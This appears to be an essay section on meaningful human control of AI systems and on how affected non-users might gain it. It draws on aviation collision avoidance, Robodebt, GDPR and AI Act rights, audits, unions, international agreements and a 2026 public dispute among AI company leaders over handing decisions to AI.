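Limiting what one human could decide improved safety here, and the system still meets both conditions for meaningful human control. It tracks a reason that everyone in both aircraft shares, and it has better information than the controller about the last few seconds before a possible collision. Engineers understand how it works, pilots train with it, and investigators can reconstruct each failure and have the rules changed. This protects people who never use the system, including passengers and people on the ground. In 1978 and 1986, before American airliners had to carry it, collisions over San Diego and a suburb of Los Angeles killed 226 people, 22 of them on the ground. The United States did not have another airliner collision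 on that scale until 2025, though better radar and air traffic control also helped.

The 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people. It happened below the height at which the collision-avoidance system gives instructions to climb or descend. Designers set that limit because an instruction to descend near the ground could itself cause a crash. A system with a known limit is easier to control than one whose users have to guess where the limit is, but somebody still has to manage the danger outside it.

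Cars are a harder case because ordinary drivers have far less training than pilots. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a way to test whether drivers of partly automated cars have control, by comparing how they behave at the wheel with how much control they feel they have. Both matter because drivers may feel in control when they aren't, or may have control but not realise it in time to use it.

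Aviation's success may not carry over to welfare or war. Everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, but a government that wants to cut spending and a claimant who needs the money can disagree about which errors matter most. Wrong benefit decisions are also harder to notice than collisions, because the victim may not know the decision was wrong and the agency may never hear about it.

An agency could still investigate a sample of its decisions. A person who would otherwise glance at 1,000 decisions a day could pick 16 at random and spend half an hour on each, which fills the same eight hours. At an error rate of 2%, this would uncover about 80 errors in a working year, each with enough detail to trace the cause. It would not help most of the people the program had wronged that day. But if an official had investigated even a few dozen Robodebt cases and asked employers for the real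 fortnightly pay, the fault in the averaging would have been obvious within a week.

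## Whether people who never use a system can help control it

Investigating a few dozen Robodebt cases would have exposed the fault. The people who received the debts could dispute their own, but they could not order an investigation and had no say in whether the program kept running. An AI system can therefore be under someone's control even though the people it affects have no control over it.

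### Who can have control

Operators, the organisations that build or run an AI system, can change its settings, retrain it or switch it off. Governments can set rules, inspect systems and punish operators. The people a system affects can complain, sue, vote or organise, but they usually have to act through a government or an operator. In Robodebt the operator was the government, so the recipients it was pursuing had to turn to another part of the same state.

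Users have some control over the systems they use. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, switch to a competitor, or complain to a company that wants to keep them as a customer. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Non-users often have neither. A benefits claimant can't take their claim to a rival agency, and the company that built the agency's software has no contract with them.

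For affected people to have real control, five conditions have to hold:

- Knowledge: they know that something has affected them.
- Attribution: they can link the effect to a particular AI system.
- Answerability: some person or organisation is obliged to respond to them.
- Power: they can get the outcome changed.
- Time: they can do so before the harm is irreversible.

A system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control without meeting any of these. It can respond to good reasons and have a responsible engineer even if nobody outside knows it exists.

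Robodebt recipients met some of the conditions. They learned of the debt by letter, the department had to handle appeals, and a tribunal could cancel the debt. But cancelling one debt left income averaging in place for everyone else, and for some families any correction came too late.

### Why affected people might deserve a say

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that a group can't vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to settle who may take part in that vote. Goodin proposes including everyone whose interests any possible decision might affect. Including only those affected by the actual decision would be circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. He accepts that his proposal could give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

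Critics take that result as a reason to reject the principle. If a bank's choice of AI model could affect customers, suppliers and competitors in 50 countries, the bank could not realistically hold a world referendum on it. Goodin discusses more practical substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or requiring it to compensate them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different problem in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects all of them, but none should get a vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person even though others have a lot to lose. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. This helps when a decision affects many people to different degrees, since someone who could lose their income would have more power than someone who might see a different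 advertisement. It doesn't solve Nozick's problem, because the four suitors have a large stake in the woman's choice.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers another reason to give people a say. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in their life, even without using it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably, but only while the master stays kind. The remedy is a check that the weaker person can rely on, such as a court or an effective way to contest decisions.

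Jonne Maas applies this idea to AI in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), arguing that developers and operators who aren't held to account can dominate the people who depend on their systems. On this view, even an accurate credit model can wrong applicants if the lender could change it at any time and nobody could make the lender explain why. Thomas Simpson has objected that nobody would ever count as free on Pettit's theory, because a large enough group could always unite to overpower anyone. That is a problem for the theory, but courts and appeals can still make abuse harder.

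The two principles support different claims. A benefits agency has power over its claimants, so the claimants can appeal to both principles. A delivery firm that automates has no such power over a rival's drivers and may not know they exist. Those drivers can argue that the firm's decision affects them, but they can much less easily argue that the firm dominates them.

### Rights over an individual decision

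The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people whether or not they use the system that makes decisions about them. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own account and contest the result.

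In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier to attribute an automated decision to the company whose system produced it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, she might not have been able to get an explanation from either of them, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

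A 2025 ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

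For someone refused a loan, these rulings help with nearly all five conditions. But Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. Regulators say a token part doesn't count, but an applicant would find it hard to prove that a reviewer had approved a score after glancing at it for a few seconds.

The EU may also change the rule. The European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that data protection authorities want to keep the ban in principle. In March, the campaign network EDRi found that the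 change seemed to have disappeared from a draft by the Council, which represents national governments, and welcomed this (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

Article 22 remains in force unchanged for now. The Council has agreed its position, but Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. Another part of the proposal could matter more to non-users. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a warning from the privacy group noyb that companies could process personal data for AI without consent, including data about people who have never been their customers. People would keep a right to object in some cases, but to use it they would have to know that a company had their data.

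### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The AI Act goes further than the GDPR because its main protections for individuals also cover decisions that AI only helps to make. They apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. An organisation must tell people when it uses such a system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess in advance how the system could affect people's rights. They write these assessments themselves, and the Act encourages them to consult affected groups but doesn't require it.

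Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously harms someone. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, such as systems that control water, gas and electricity. So a household that loses power because of a faulty AI system can't use Article 86 to find out why.

Most of these protections were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed many of them a few days earlier (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

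| Protection | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions (GDPR) | Since May 2018 |
| Notice that someone is talking to an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without consent | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Notice that high-risk AI helped to decide someone's case | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment of effects on people's rights | From 2 December 2027 |
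| Explanation of a decision based on high-risk AI | Formally since 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems public authorities already use | By 2 August 2030 |

Article 86, the right to an explanation, isn't in any of the three parts of the Act that the amendment postpones. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed. A claimant who asked for an explanation today might have to persuade a court that the right is already in effect.

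According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the deadline is exempt from the Act's requirements until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An explanatory passage in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the exemption to later copies, so a supplier that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same system afterwards if its design stays the same. Some people applying to private lenders for loans could therefore wait much longer for these protections than people claiming benefits from public authorities.

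Officially, the delay happened because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, so complying would have cost far more than expected. That is a fair reason, since people gain little from a right that nobody can enforce. But the harm from waiting falls largely on people who had no part in causing the delay.

Even the notice rule now in force leaves gaps for non-users. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, explains that a company must tell people when they talk directly to a chatbot, but not when an employee uses AI to help answer them. Someone who phones an insurer could hear an answer written by AI without knowing it. The high-risk rules are stricter about human involvement, because adding a person to the process doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk. But suppliers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task.

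### Harms that no single decision causes

Rights of this kind assume that somebody made a decision about a particular person, but some harms are visible only across many decisions. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 equally creditworthy applicants from each of two towns, and its model rejects 1,000 from one and 1,200 from the other. About 200 people in the second town lost a loan because of the difference, but none of the 1,200 can tell whether they are among them. Even if each got an accurate explanation of their own rejection, they could not see the bias from it.

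In the labour market, there may be no decision to explain. If a delivery firm loses its customers to an automated rival and dismisses a driver, the rival's AI never processed the driver's data. The AI Act's workplace rules don't help the driver either, because they concern an employer's use of AI on its own staff or applicants. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the uses they cover, such as recruitment, monitoring and dismissal. Anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, even if no system made a decision about them, but a firm that lawfully automates its vans hasn't breached it.

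Cultural change is even harder to contest. If AI-written songs and articles gradually change what people value, each one has almost no effect by itself, and a court could not order a company to restore people's old taste in music. Such a change would be what Hacker and colleagues call collective harm. An individual can describe and object to it, but has no personal harm to sue over.

A right to refuse would be a poor answer to such harms because it would let one person veto what millions of others may use. The people affected need ways to decide together.

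### Acting together

Legislation can protect people who don't know that they need it. The EU's new ban on AI that produces fake intimate images is an example, since most victims never used the software. It covers systems designed for this purpose, and others that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies without a victim having to discover the tool, trace the image and sue. But legislation takes time. The scandal over Grok's images broke around the start of 2026, and the ban took effect in December. That was quick for an EU law, but too late to help people whose pictures had already spread.

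Public audits can find patterns that individuals can't see, such as the difference between the two towns. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. The auditors had a legal right to see the systems and didn't need a complaint to start.

Audits work less well when organisations can decide for themselves whether they need one. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

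Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Amsterdam developed standard contract terms that require suppliers to provide the information needed to explain and check their algorithms. Agent Liability EU warns that if an organisation doesn't secure this information in advance, it may discover the problem only when someone complains. Procurement rules can work faster than new laws, but they don't affect private landlords or employers.

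Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to study a question and make recommendations. Random selection includes non-users, whom a company would miss if it asked only its customers. Based on Microsoft's figures, an assembly of 100 people drawn from the world's working-age population would include about 81 who don't use generative AI. Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens to discuss AI in 2024, but such panels usually only advise. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more influence because the government followed it with a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution.

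Workers can bargain together through unions. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. Because the agreement covered the major studios, none of them could gain an advantage over the others by ignoring the limits. A union contract with a single delivery firm wouldn't bind that firm's competitors.

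Communities may also refuse a technology altogether. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A student who refuses AI on their own may have to compete for grades with classmates who use it. If the whole district refuses, that pressure is much smaller, at least for work done in class.

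These bans don't stop students from using AI at home, where a school can't easily check, and they also affect pupils who would have learned more with it. A rule about students' use doesn't by itself control what software a district uses to make decisions about them. The students most affected can't vote, so adults exercise control on their behalf.

The restrictions could at least produce useful evidence. Parikh and colleagues compare AI exposure to drinking alcohol, which depends on both personal preference and taxes, and suggest treating rule changes as natural experiments. Researchers could compare students in the two districts with similar students elsewhere, including those who never used AI before the bans.

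### People in other countries

Laws, audits and school boards work best for people who live where they apply. Several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but about 96% of the world's population lives elsewhere, and most of those people can't vote in US elections.

Suing the developer is possible in principle but difficult. Rohingya refugees sued Facebook's owner in California in 2021 over its role in Myanmar, and a federal court dismissed the case. Courts closer to the victims may be more willing to hear such claims. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case alleging that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hatred during the war in Ethiopia. The claimants still have to prove what the algorithms did, and the company holds most of the evidence.

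People often have better options against the local organisation that uses an AI system than against its foreign developer. If a Kenyan bank uses an American model to reject someone, the bank is subject to Kenyan law, which includes a right, similar to the EU's, against fully automated decisions. A large market can also impose rules on foreign developers, as the EU does with its AI Act, which covers systems from abroad if people use their output in the EU. A small country has less leverage because a developer might stop serving it.

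Agreements between the United States and China could reduce some of the worst dangers to everyone else. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China stated in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

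Keeping people involved might make an accidental war less likely, which would benefit every country. But the people involved would answer to Washington or Beijing, as would those running the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments announced in September. A third country could suffer from an incident without learning what the two governments had told each other about it.

Other countries can take part in international discussions about AI through the United Nations. In 2025, the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue open to all member states, though neither can give orders to a developer. In November 2026, a UN arms conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*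 (2026), experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a proposal, including small countries and those building the weapons.

### Three people

Which of the five conditions fail depends on the person. The failures differ, for example, between a claimant in the EU whose benefits stop because a program wrongly flags them for fraud, a driver whose employer loses its customers to an automated competitor, and a Zambian saver whose bank goes offline after criminals attack it with help from an American AI model.

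| Condition | Benefits claimant | Displaced driver | Zambian saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, when the money stops | Yes, when the job ends | Yes, when the bank goes offline |
| Attribution | Only if the agency reveals the program's role | Partly, since AI is one of several possible causes | Probably not without the developer's records |
| Answerability | The agency and the courts | Nobody, as far as the competitor's AI is concerned | The bank, but probably not the developer |
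| Power | An appeal can restore the payment | Only through politics or a union | The bank can restore the account, but the saver can't change the model |
| Time | Perhaps not before the rent is due | Usually not | Perhaps for the savings, but not for the attack |

The claimant is closest to having control, and the agency could fix much of the remaining problem by paying people until it decides their appeals. That would be expensive if most of its suspicions were right, because most of the money would go to people who weren't entitled to it. If 1,000 people each received €200 a week during an eight-week appeal, the total would be €1.6 million. People entitled to the money would receive €32,000 of that if 2% of the suspicions were wrong, and €480,000 if 30% were wrong. An agency needs to know how often its program makes mistakes before it can judge what fair treatment would cost.

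The driver needs a political remedy because no individual right could hold a competitor responsible for lawful automation. Taxes on the gains from automation could pay for retraining or a replacement income, and a sector-wide agreement could slow automation. Workers can win such measures more easily while employers and governments still need their labor, because automation can later take away that leverage.

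The Zambian saver mainly lacks information. Developers keep records of what people do with models that run on the developers' computers, and they could share evidence of an attack with regulators in the country where it happened. They would not have these records for a model the criminals had downloaded. Zambia would also depend on the developer's cooperation unless a treaty or American law required it.

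### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep control. The news site Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed the report, saying that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

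Executives at Anthropic's rivals had already objected to giving up control to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that if curing cancer meant "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", this was "a terrible sales pitch".

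Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also complained that "some AI CEOs" say AI should be just a tool without "actually doing anything different in their products". But his earlier remarks help explain the suspicion. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give orders to people and to other AI. In February 2026 he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

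Amodei's comment about life-critical decisions is a prediction, not a recommendation, and may concern tasks rather than political power. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes AI "running the world" from AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He rejects AI running the world because he thinks the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

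The distinction is useful, and aviation's collision-avoidance system shows that people can hand over a particular decision without losing control of the rules. The distinction is harder to apply to public services. An agency may see deciding whether someone committed benefit fraud as a routine task, but to the claimant it is an exercise of government power. The rivals want humans to keep control, but their statements don't settle who should hold it. If OpenAI or Meta kept a person in charge of every model, people outside the company could still have no way to hold that person accountable.
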